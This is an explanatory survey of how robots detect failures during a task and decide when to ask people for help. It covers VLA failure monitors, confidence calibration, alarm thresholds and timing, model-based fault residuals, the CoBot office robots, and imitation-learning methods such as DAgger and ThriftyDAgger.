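# How robots detect their own failures and decide when to ask humans for help

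## What it takes for a robot to notice failure and ask for help

Failure detection in robotics is the study of how a robot can tell, while it is still working, that its task is going wrong. Related research examines when the robot should then ask a person for help. A failure monitor is software that detects failures by scoring a run as it happens and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In a help request, the robot asks a person to provide information, make a choice or take over. A robotaxi may send its request to a remote operator miles away, while a laboratory arm may send one to the researcher beside it.

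In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a user tells a robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. Even if the user specifies the plastic bowl, the microwave door may open with a push-button when every microwave in the robot's training data had a handle. The scene is then out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the robot's model learned from. Or the kitchen may be familiar, but the bowl slips out of the gripper halfway across the counter.

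Any of these runs can fail, either because the robot does not reach the goal or because it does harm on the way. Experiments mostly record only whether the robot reached the goal. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a study of failure monitors for general-purpose robot models, labels a run as failed if the robot does not accomplish the task, so a run in which the arm heats the right bowl after sweeping a cup to the floor would count as a success. In a silent failure, the robot raises no alarm and does not ask for help. This happened in simulation in *SAFE*, when two models missed their grasp and still went on to the placing movement. Only a separate monitor that the researchers had attached flagged the error.

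When a bowl slips from a robot's grasp, the robot has to decide whether anything has gone wrong and, separately, whether to tell a person. If the bowl is plastic and has landed upright on the counter, the robot may only need to pick it up again. Talk of robots that "know when they need help" tends to run these decisions together. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting a failure and deciding whether to intervene as separate problems, because a correct alarm can come too late for any remedy and a false one can interrupt a run that was going well.

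The robot must then decide what to ask. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that makes two kinds of request. If several of the movements it is considering could fit the instruction, it asks the user a question in words. If none would do the job, it asks the person to correct the movement directly, which takes far more effort. Because users hesitate over unclear questions, the robot in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) asks about one visible attribute that separates the candidates well. For example, "The white bowl or the grey one?" is easier to answer than "Which bowl do you mean?" An alarm that doesn't identify the kind of failure gives the robot little help in choosing what to ask, which is one reason *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes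 a monitor that predicts the kind of failure as well as its likelihood.

Most recent work on monitors concerns robots that run on a learned policy, a function from what the robot observes to what it does next. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and returns movement commands. Developers typically start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Many VLAs predict several movements at once. At time t, the model outputs an action chunk of H movements, a(t) to a(t+H−1). The robot executes some or all of them, and the model then predicts a new chunk from fresh images. A monitor that takes its signal from the policy therefore gets a new reading only once per chunk, which was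 every eight or ten steps in the tests of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. These models need monitoring, since Gu and colleagues' summary of evaluations up to 2025 puts their success at 80 to 90 percent on tasks from training and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

### Why a confident model can be wrong

It is tempting to let the model watch itself. OpenVLA, an openly released VLA, writes each movement as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the motion, such as a rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the robot executes the most probable. The average of the winning probabilities looks like a measure of confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined whether it is a calibrated one. If C is the stated confidence and Y equals 1 when the run succeeds, calibration requires

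P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value of c: of the runs that start at 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should succeed.

Training does not guarantee that a model's confidence will indicate whether a run will succeed, because the model learns to predict the next movement and its probabilities concern that movement. Zollo and Zemel tracked confidence through 500 simulated runs for each set of tasks. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was widest about halfway through and closed again towards the end. Their explanation is that a policy can be confident about its next movement even after the task has become impossible. For example, a robot that has dropped a bowl may still be highly confident about how to lower its empty gripper into the microwave.

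Models that plan or judge in words have the same weakness. Language models tend to produce plausible but wrong plans with confidence, so Ren and colleagues designed KnowNo to make the robot ask whenever more than one plan remains credible. When Yuan and colleagues had a VLM choose among candidate movements, they found that it might pick one even when all were faulty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) lists systematic overconfidence as a recurring caveat for systems that ask questions when their uncertainty is high. If such a system underestimates its uncertainty, it won't ask when it should.

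Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate does not settle what the robot should do when it is uncertain. The standard account, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) set out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divides uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as with the push-button door, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and no amount of data removes it. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a passing noise that keeps the robot from correctly recognizing what the user said.

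The ambiguous bowl fits this scheme badly. No further training will reveal which bowl this user has in mind, because the sentence does not contain the answer. The uncertainty therefore looks irreducible, but the robot can remove it by asking one question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper about chatbots and other language-model agents, call this underspecification uncertainty and argue that the old division loses its meaning once a system can ask. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already warned that the two categories are not absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises the opposite objection, that some gaps in knowledge, such as a robot's ignorance of metal bowls after training only on plastic ones, cannot be closed by any amount of the usual data, though a single sample from elsewhere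 would close them.

A robot that can call a person benefits from distinguishing ambiguous requests from missing knowledge, because the two require different help. It can clarify an ambiguous request by asking a question, but when it lacks knowledge, it often needs a person to demonstrate the task or take over. If it cannot open a door, for example, asking "Which bowl?" will get an answer that it cannot use.

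### False alarms and missed failures

A monitor can raise a false alarm, interrupting a run that would have succeeded, or it can miss a failure. Suppose the robot attempts the bowl task 100 times, failing 20 times and succeeding 80 times. The monitor scores each run from 0 to 1 at every moment. It raises an alarm if the score ever crosses the threshold, so whether a run triggers an alarm depends on its highest score.

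| Alarm threshold | Failures with an alarm (of 20) | Missed failures | False alarms (of 80 successes) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. At the middle threshold of 0.5, it is 16 of 20. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, which is 8 of 80 at that threshold. Lowering the same monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches three more failures but interrupts 16 more successful runs. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 interrupts six fewer successful runs but misses six more failures.

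A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate are only useful together. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) tested ten versions of an existing monitor on a robot arm that carried objects on a flat tray at top speed. All ten detected every failure, but only because they flagged every run. In simulation, fewer than four in ten of their alarms were correct.

A common way to compare monitors without choosing a threshold is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The 20 failures and 80 successes in the 100 runs above form 1,600 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the failure scores higher, and as half a point if both scores fall between the same neighbouring thresholds,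 which is treated as a tie. The total is 1,460 points out of 1,600, an AUROC of about 0.91.

By this measure, token probabilities detect failure little better than chance, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. Gu and colleagues turned them into a failure score in four different ways. The average AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 on tasks the researchers had used to train their monitors, and from 0.54 to 0.62 on new tasks.

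A high AUROC can mislead too. In the simulated runs of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failures lasted until the time limit of 220 steps. The failures were therefore the longest runs by construction, and a monitor that only counted elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000. One of their real monitors, which counts how long the arm has barely moved, scored 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 when given only an early part of each.

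### Alarms that come too late

That gap matters because most scores do not measure whether an alarm was useful. If the bowl is glass and it slips and breaks at step 60, an alarm at step 200 raises the detection rate as much as one at step 50, even though it comes too late to prevent the break.

Detection time is the obvious supplement. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, define it as the first moment t at which the score passes the threshold, and as infinite if it never does. They then average over only the failed runs in which an alarm came. Gu and colleagues average over all failed runs and treat a missed failure as if the alarm had come at the very end. At the threshold of 0.7 in the table, the monitor catches ten failures of twenty. If those ten alarms come on average 40 percent of the way through the run, the detection time is 0.40 by the first method and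 0.70 by the second. The first method makes a monitor that catches only the early, obvious failures look better than it is.

Neither average is measured from the moment when things went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures the lag between that moment and the alarm as a fraction of the run's length. One version of the SAFE monitor was late in three of four settings, in the worst by more than a quarter of the run. Gu and colleagues had compared their alarms with failure times marked by people, and judged that the monitor could act early, potentially before the failure. The newer figures come from the developers of a rival monitor, who used a language model, GPT-5.2, to mark the onset of failure, so the lags are less certain than reporting them to three decimal places implies.

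Under a stricter standard, an alarm must come while an intervention can still work. Shangguan and colleagues replayed each failing run and applied the emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object still fell, they tried an earlier point, and if it stayed on the tray, a later one, until they found the last step at which stopping saved it. They score any alarm after that step as an error. *CheckVLA* (2026) applies a similar test to repairs. It counts an alarm as timely only if the robot has already visibly gone off course and a corrected chunk of movements can take effect before no tested repair can restore success.

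A robot can have very little time to get help before a failure becomes unrecoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the simulator at each chunk boundary and restarted failed runs from there many times. They called a point recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least one half. Of 66 failures by a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, only 14 had a recoverable point when the robot simply carried on, and the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. When the robot instead followed a fixed routine of freezing, letting go, drawing back and trying again, 33 failures had a recoverable point, and the last typically came at step 64. The monitor that checks for a stalled arm raised its alarms at step 133 on average, though alarms at random times also came too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures. A person at the controls might also rescue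 cases that defeated this crude routine, the only one the researchers tried, but would need time to notice the request, look at the scene and respond.

Earlier alarms can also interrupt runs that would have succeeded, as Zollo and Zemel showed with a simulated robot that had to put a wine bottle on a rack. They proposed halting the robot when its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task, but only if the gripper was close to an object or touching one. In two runs, confidence began below the limit. In one of them, the robot went on to knock the bottle over, and the rule could have stopped it before contact. In the other, the robot regained confidence and succeeded, so an alarm based on low confidence alone would have interrupted a good run. In another successful run, confidence dropped below the limit during the grasp, and the rule would have halted the robot unnecessarily.

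## Fixed limits, fault models and the first robots that asked passers-by, up to 2014

The simplest way to detect a failing motor or sensor is to set a fixed limit and sound an alarm when a measured value, such as a motor's temperature, leaves its permitted range. Isermann, in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, counts limit checking among the classical approaches and says that it usually does not allow a diagnosis. A high temperature reading, for example, could come from a worn bearing, a jammed joint or a broken thermometer.

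Engineers had a special reason to want more than this for robots, which often work in places that are dangerous or hard for people to reach, as Visinsky, Walker and Cavallaro point out in *Fault Detection and Fault Tolerance in Robotics*. If someone has to go in to repair every broken component, the robot saves little.

### Comparing a robot with a model of itself

Model-based fault detection uses a mathematical model of the healthy machine to predict what a sensor should read. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual. It should stay near zero while the machine is healthy, so a clear departure from zero suggests a fault.

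Suppose the model calculates that the shoulder joint of the arm carrying the bowl needs 10 newton-metres of torque at this moment: 8 to hold the arm against gravity, 1 to accelerate it and 1 to overcome friction. If the motor and gearbox deliver 5 newton-metres per ampere, the predicted current is 2.0 amperes. The sensor reads 2.9 amperes, so the residual is 0.9 amperes.

To decide whether 0.9 is too much, engineers need a limit above zero, because models are imperfect and measurements noisy. In practice a residual is never zero, as *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) notes. *Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models* (2023) uses a common recipe:

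δ = μ + wσ

Here μ is the average of the residuals in the training data, σ is their standard deviation, and w is a whole number the engineer picks. If the healthy joint's residuals averaged 0.1 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.1, then w = 3 puts the limit at 0.4, and the shoulder joint sets off the alarm. A fixed limit on the current itself would miss the fault if the healthy joint draws 3.5 amperes in its fastest movements, because the limit would have to be above 3.5 and the faulty joint's reading is only 2.9.

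One residual rarely identifies the broken part. Suppose the engineers add a second, the difference between the joint's speed according to its encoder (the sensor that reads the joint's angle) and its speed according to a separate sensor on the motor. Different faults now leave different patterns:

| Fault | Current residual | Speed residual |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing adds friction | Above limit | Normal |
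| Motor's speed sensor fails | Normal | Above limit |
| Joint encoder sticks | Above limit | Above limit |

The stuck encoder changes both residuals because both calculations use its reading. A faulty current sensor would produce the same pattern as the worn bearing, so telling them apart would require a third residual. In *An Identification Scheme for Robot Actuator Faults*, De Luca and Mattone (2005) gave each possible motor fault in a robot arm its own residual, so the residual that changed also identified the faulty motor.

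As with any failure monitor, a lower limit raises more false alarms and a higher one misses more failures. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) sets its limit so that the probability of a false alarm at any one time step stays below a chosen value, but even a small probability adds up over the many steps in a run. If the noise in the shoulder joint follows a normal distribution, only about 0.13 percent of healthy readings exceed a limit three standard deviations above the mean. A system that checks the joint 100 times a second takes 6,000 readings a minute, and would raise about eight false alarms in that minute if the errors were independent. Waiting for several high readings in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but the system would also take longer to detect real failures.

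Another remedy is to vary the limit. A model that ignores some of the arm's dynamics may be accurate when the arm moves slowly but inaccurate when it moves fast, so one limit does not suit both. Visinsky, Cavallaro and Walker (1994), in *Adaptive Fault Detection and Tolerance for Robots*, adjusted the limits according to the arm's path, its posture and any faults it already had.

Residuals work well for faults that engineers can list in advance, in parts that they can model. They are much less useful for detecting failures in the task. Suppose the model of the shoulder joint includes the weight of the bowl, and the gripper is 60 centimetres from the joint. If a 500-gram glass bowl slips out, the motor current falls by about 0.6 amperes, and a limit on the size of the residual would detect the drop. If a 100-gram plastic bowl slips out, the current falls by only about 0.12 amperes, which is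 too little to distinguish from noise. If the arm carries the right bowl to the wrong shelf, every motor draws the predicted current, so the residuals do not reveal the mistake.

### Robots that asked people in the corridor

A robot in an office can get help more easily than one in a reactor, because people are already walking past. At Carnegie Mellon University, Manuela Veloso's group built the CoBots, wheeled robots that could find their way around a building but had no arms. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a CoBot that guided visitors through a day of meetings and, in return, had them do what it could not. The robot had a probability of success for each action and asked for help when that probability was below a threshold. Its probability of opening a door was zero, so it always asked for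 help with doors.

Navigation was harder because the robot did not always need help. It used Wi-Fi signals to estimate its location as a set of possible positions on the map. The researchers measured its uncertainty by checking whether the positions in the best cluster had a standard deviation of more than two metres, and whether they implied different next moves, such as turning or driving on. When the robot asked for help, the visitor clicked on their location on a map, and the robot generated a new set of possible positions around that point.

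The team then compared rules for asking on a schedule of twelve meetings, 818 metres of driving on one floor:

| When the robot asked | Questions | Time waiting for answers | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 s | 1,666 s |
| Guesses too spread out | 25 | 200 s | 1,523 s |
| Guesses disagreed on the next move | 38 | 304 s | 1,495 s |
| Either | 62 | 496 s | 1,511 s |
| Both | 8 | 64 s | 1,547 s |

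Every rule for asking cut the driving time, because a robot that knew where it was overshot fewer rooms and junctions. With waiting time included, only the robot using the strictest rule finished sooner than the one that never asked, by 39 seconds in about 28 minutes. Under that rule the robot never asked in a corridor, because even if it was unsure how far along it was, its next move would be to keep going whatever the answer.

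The waiting time works out to exactly eight seconds per question under every rule, which looks more like a fixed value assigned to each question than a measurement of people answering. If visitors had answered more slowly, even the strictest rule could have lost its small advantage. Five actual visitors, all new to the building, also tried the robot on a shorter schedule. Four thought it asked too often, and one thought the number of questions was about right. Four said they would use it again, and the fifth said he would if it asked less.

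By 2012 the group had opened a later robot, CoBot-2, to everyone in the building. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes a deployment on four floors, for two hours every weekday over two weeks. The programmers knew that the robot had no arms to press lift buttons, so the planner marked the lift in advance as a place to stop and ask for help, and no monitor had to detect a failure. The robot asked whoever was there to press the button, say which lift was going its way and hold the door. Once inside, it asked them to press the floor number and tell it when they arrived.

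CoBot-2 completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent about a quarter of that time waiting for people, with 62 minutes spent waiting for help with the lift and 78 waiting for users to hand over an object, take a delivery or confirm that it could go. If someone wrongly told the robot that it had reached its floor, it could detect the mistake by reading a marker on the ceiling outside the lift, then ask for help to get back in. It had no such check for deliveries. If nobody pressed the button to confirm a delivery, the robot marked the task as complete and left, so the 140 may include some failed deliveries.

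After five minutes without help, CoBot-2 emailed the researchers. It could also go and find someone. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) presents a way to decide when it should. In the paper's survey of 50 people, most thought the robot should seek help at the lift before disturbing anyone in an office. If office helpers walked to the lift and found somebody already there, 47 percent would help again within eight hours, compared with 69 percent if the lobby had been empty.

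Their rule for leaving comes from the problem of whether to rent or buy skis when you do not know how often you will ski. The robot waits for as long as fetching someone would take, then goes to fetch someone if nobody has come. This never takes more than twice as long as leaving at once. If fetching takes three minutes, the worst case is six. On a simulated floor where someone came to the lift every five minutes, a robot following this rule visited half as many offices as one that went straight to them. Where someone came every ten minutes, it visited 20 percent fewer.

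In the real building, people's curiosity about the robot at first made help easier to find. When the robot simply waited at the lift, it found help after one minute on average over 66 tasks, rather than the five to ten minutes the researchers had expected, because people were following it around. By the time the team tried the new rule, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited 190 seconds on average before it went looking for help.

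### Choosing words that a helper can act on

A CoBot could ask for help in fixed phrases because lift buttons stay where they are, but a robot building furniture has to ask about objects that move. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small robots that assembled an IKEA table. The plan had 48 steps and took about ten minutes when nothing failed, but something failed roughly every two minutes.

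The system detected failures by comparing expected and observed conditions, much as a residual does, but it checked the task rather than the robot's hardware. Each step in the plan had conditions that had to be true before and after it. After "pick up the leg", for example, the robot had to be holding the leg. If it was not, the system paused, worked out what a person could do to fix the problem, and asked for that help. It could detect that a leg had slipped out of a gripper even when every motor worked. It depended on hand-written conditions and on motion-capture cameras that tracked every part, robot and person in the room, which few homes have.

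The hard part was the wording. Suppose two white legs are in view and the robot needs the one on the black table. A simple method would pick the sentence that best fits the wanted action. It prefers "Give me the white leg", because every added phrase is one more thing that might fit imperfectly. The researchers instead modelled the listener, scoring each sentence by

fit to the wanted action ÷ total fit to all the actions a listener might take

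With invented numbers, if the short sentence fits both legs at 0.9, it scores 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5. If "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" fits the intended leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, it scores 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so the robot says the longer sentence. The method is called inverse semantics because it runs a model for understanding language backwards, from the action to the words.

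The team first showed online workers a scene and a request and had them choose the matching action from five videos. When the request was "Help me", 21 percent chose correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. The share rose to 47 percent with fixed templates such as "Please hand me part 2", 64 percent with the listener model and 94 percent with requests written by people. Many workers thought "near the black table" meant under it.

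In the user study in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, 16 people each spent fifteen minutes on their own assembly job and helped the robots only when asked. Half heard "Please help me" and half heard the specific requests. The specific requests raised the share of interventions without an error from 57 to 78 percent. They also seemed to raise the share that succeeded within the one-minute limit from 70 to 80 percent. Excluding interventions in which the person handed a part to a robot, they seemed to cut the time per intervention from 33 to 25 seconds. With so few people, these last two differences could be chance.

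The robots made 102 requests in the study. The experimenters also had to step in 39 times because the hardware was at risk or the software had crashed or got caught in a loop. The list of conditions did not cover these failures, and a person watching had to notice them.

### Simple rules that stayed in use

Researchers still use residuals and waiting rules, as they did on early robots. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) describes a system that compares a rover's heading and speed with a reference model and adjusts the limits as the rover's inputs change, to reduce false alarms. In 2026, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a simple monitor that measures how long an arm has barely moved.

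In *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, Arlt, Reister and colleagues compared the CoBot method with a newer one. Their robot presses lift buttons itself and asks people for help only when they block its way or it cannot press. In simulation it succeeded in 91 percent of runs, against 65 percent for a robot that always asked, as the CoBots did, and 47 percent for one that never asked. The robot that always asked failed every time when nobody stood outside the lift, but it was about 15 seconds faster when someone was already standing at the buttons, because the newer robot asked that person to move aside and then pressed the button itself. The simulated people always cooperated, which real people may not. The real robot pressed buttons successfully in only about half its attempts, and a person had to step in after a failed press because the robot could not check whether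 a press had registered.

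## Learned policies that hand back control when a state looks new or risky, 2016 to 2021

The CoBots' programmers could list the places where the robots would need help, such as lifts, because the robots had no arms to press the buttons. Nobody can write such a list for a policy that learned its movements from recordings of people, because its weak points depend on what the recordings included, and the robot may reach them only after making a small mistake.

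### How an imitator drifts off course

In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task and developers train a network to reproduce the person's action in each recorded state. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the angles of the robot's joints and the position of a bowl. Ordinary machine learning assumes that new cases will resemble the training cases. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because each action changes the states the policy faces next. Errors therefore compound, and their upper bound on how much worse the policy performs than the demonstrator grows with the square of the task's length.

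Suppose a policy makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps while it is in demonstrated states. If it always stays in those states, it averages 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. If its first mistake takes the robot somewhere nobody demonstrated, and every later action is also wrong, it averages about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first average to 0.2 and nearly quadruples the second to about 18.8.

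Skilled demonstrators make this worse. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that a good driver avoids the states that lead to crashes, so the recordings don't show how to get out of those states. Similarly, a demonstrator who never fumbles a bowl doesn't show the robot how to recover one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The partly trained policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy.

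DAgger is tiring and awkward for a human expert, who has to give the correct action for every state. Zhang and Cho note that people drive badly when the car does not respond to their steering. Some versions of DAgger also pass control back and forth at random, which feels to the driver like a lag in the controls. It is easier for a person to take full control for a while, but then someone has to decide when the person should take over.

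### Leaving the decision to the person

In human-gated methods, the person watching decides when to take over, while robot-gated methods leave that decision to the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still uses this division.

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the human decides when to take over. A driver watched a half-trained policy steer a real car among simulated parked cars, took over by turning the wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. The researchers added only the driver's actions while in control to the training data. In a test on the car, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too short to give these differences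 much statistical weight.

The method suits only tasks in which a person can spot danger and react quickly, as its developers acknowledge. It also requires that person's full attention, even when the robot needs no help, so one person could not use it to supervise a warehouse full of robots.

### Asking when the robot would disagree with the person

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, hands control to the expert when the robot's action would probably differ too much from the expert's. The robot cannot check this without asking the expert, so the researchers trained a second network to predict it. This network classifies each state as "safe" or "unsafe" from the driving policy's internal activations. A state counted as unsafe if the policy's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference of 0.0025). They chose this limit so that about a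 fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe.

In a racing simulator, a policy trained only by behaviour cloning could not drive reliably alone, but it completed its laps when a second network could hand control to an expert. The expert drove 7 percent of the time on an empty track and 11 percent in traffic. It was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated track and could take over instantly, whereas a person would need time to look up and understand the scene.

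*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) includes the time spent switching control between robot and person in its calculation. Suppose each switch takes as long as 15 actions, and each takeover needs two switches. Ten takeovers of two actions each would take as long as 320 actions, while two takeovers of ten actions each would take as long as 80, although the person performs 20 actions in both cases.

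SafeDAgger tends to produce a burdensome series of short takeovers when a state is near the limit for asking for help, because it uses the same prediction to ask and to return control to the robot. LazyDAgger asks in the same way but has a stricter rule for returning control. While the person is in control, the robot can compare its proposed action with the person's actual one, and it resumes only when the difference is well below the limit for asking. The gap between the two limits avoids constant switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21.

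The researchers tested both rules on a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. Without help, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials. SafeDAgger's rule led to two successes and 53 switches of control, and LazyDAgger's to eight successes and 21 switches. The person performed more actions under LazyDAgger, 43 against 34, but in longer stretches that got the cloth past the difficult stages. LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because the robot did not ask for help when its action was far from the person's. Three of SafeDAgger's failures had the same cause. LazyDAgger's stricter rule for handing back control could not prevent such failures, since it applies only after the robot has asked for help.

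Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. An arm moving through empty air can safely take a very different path from the person's, while a small difference during grasping can ruin the attempt. A single limit on disagreement will be too strict for the first situation or too loose for the second.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a state is

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a second test that uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The test measures how much the networks' outputs differ. The networks tend to agree in states like those in the training data and to disagree elsewhere.

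Suppose five copies of a policy each propose how far to lower the gripper. Over a familiar counter, they propose 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 millimetres, a variance of 0.4. Over an unfamiliar sink, they propose −5, 2, 10, 18 and 25, a variance of 115.6. The average is 10 millimetres both times, so the difference doesn't show in the movement.

Menda and colleagues call this variance the policy's doubt. In EnsembleDAgger, the policy may act only if its doubt is low and its average action is close to the expert's. The researchers compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, which has so few variables that they could plot every state. They made each condition allow the policy to act in the same number of states. The states with low doubt clustered around the demonstrated ones, while those where the policy's average action was close to the expert's were scattered, and some lay in dangerous regions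 where the two matched by chance.

The paper gave no method for choosing the limit on doubt. Kelly and colleagues set theirs by recording the policy's doubt each time the driver took over and averaging the last quarter of the readings. They then started a simulated car close to parked cars. It collided about every 1,650 metres when it started in states with doubt below the limit, and every 133 metres when it started in states above it. This way of setting the limit requires someone to watch the robot during training, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) still describes such limits as difficult to set in advance. It controls the ensemble's spread during training to fit a limit the developers have already chosen.

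Ensembles are one of several tools for out-of-distribution detection, but their computation grows with the number of networks. Dropout gets a similar spread of predictions from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Menda and colleagues compared several methods on a curve with only eight known points. The ensembles came closest to a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data but which requires a lot of computation on large datasets.

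Other scores are based on the input instead of the proposed action. To measure reconstruction error, developers train a network to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The network usually rebuilds familiar scenes well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests a new kind of scene. To measure distance in feature space, they use a trained network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then calculate how far a new image's list is from those of the training images. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso in which the robot asked for a demonstration when its confidence was low, with a limit of three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. Later monitors apply the same scores to generative policies, which sample their movements from a learned distribution.

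### Two reasons to ask: ThriftyDAgger

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help if a state is novel or if it is unlikely to finish the task from that state. It measures novelty with an ensemble of five networks that each propose a movement, averaging the variance of their proposals across the dimensions of the movement.

The second score is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

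where Q(s, a) is a network's estimate of the probability that the robot will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The researchers trained this network on runs by the robot and the person. In states where the task was complete, the target was 1. In every other state, it was 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state. High values therefore spread backwards along successful runs, while states that led nowhere kept low ones. The factor of 0.9999 makes little difference, since a certain success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99.

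The robot hands over control if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

The robot asks for help if either the novelty score or the risk estimate is high. It needs the novelty score because the risk estimate is only reliable in states like those the network trained on. In a new state, the novelty score triggers the request whatever the risk estimate is.

The user chooses a budget, the share of steps on which the robot should ask, and the system calculates δ and β from it. With a budget of 1 percent, δ is the 99th percentile of novelty scores in the states the robot has already visited, and β is the same percentile of risk scores. The system recalculates both limits after every run. Because either score can trigger a request, a budget of 1 percent can produce requests on up to about 2 percent of steps. In the main simulated trial, novelty triggered requests on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79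 percent.

The robot asks for help when its risk is among the highest 1 percent of past values. It resumes control only when the risk falls below the median and the person's action and its own differ by less than they do on average in states the person has visited.

The cost to the person is

B = C(L + I)

Here B is the burden in one run, C the number of takeovers, L the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I the average number of actions per takeover, with time measured in actions. If switching takes 30 actions per takeover, two takeovers of ten actions each give 2 × (30 + 10) = 80, as in the LazyDAgger example. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main demand on the supervisor in a human-gated method.

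### Rings, cables and card games

In the main simulated trial, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The interactive methods began with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. Behaviour cloning had no such help, so the researchers gave it 45 demonstrations. They then tested each policy alone and with help. The counts of human actions below exclude the initial demonstrations.

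| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Takeovers in training | Human actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 84 | 4,153 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 87 | 936 |

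ThriftyDAgger did best without human help, and with help it succeeded in all 20 runs. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

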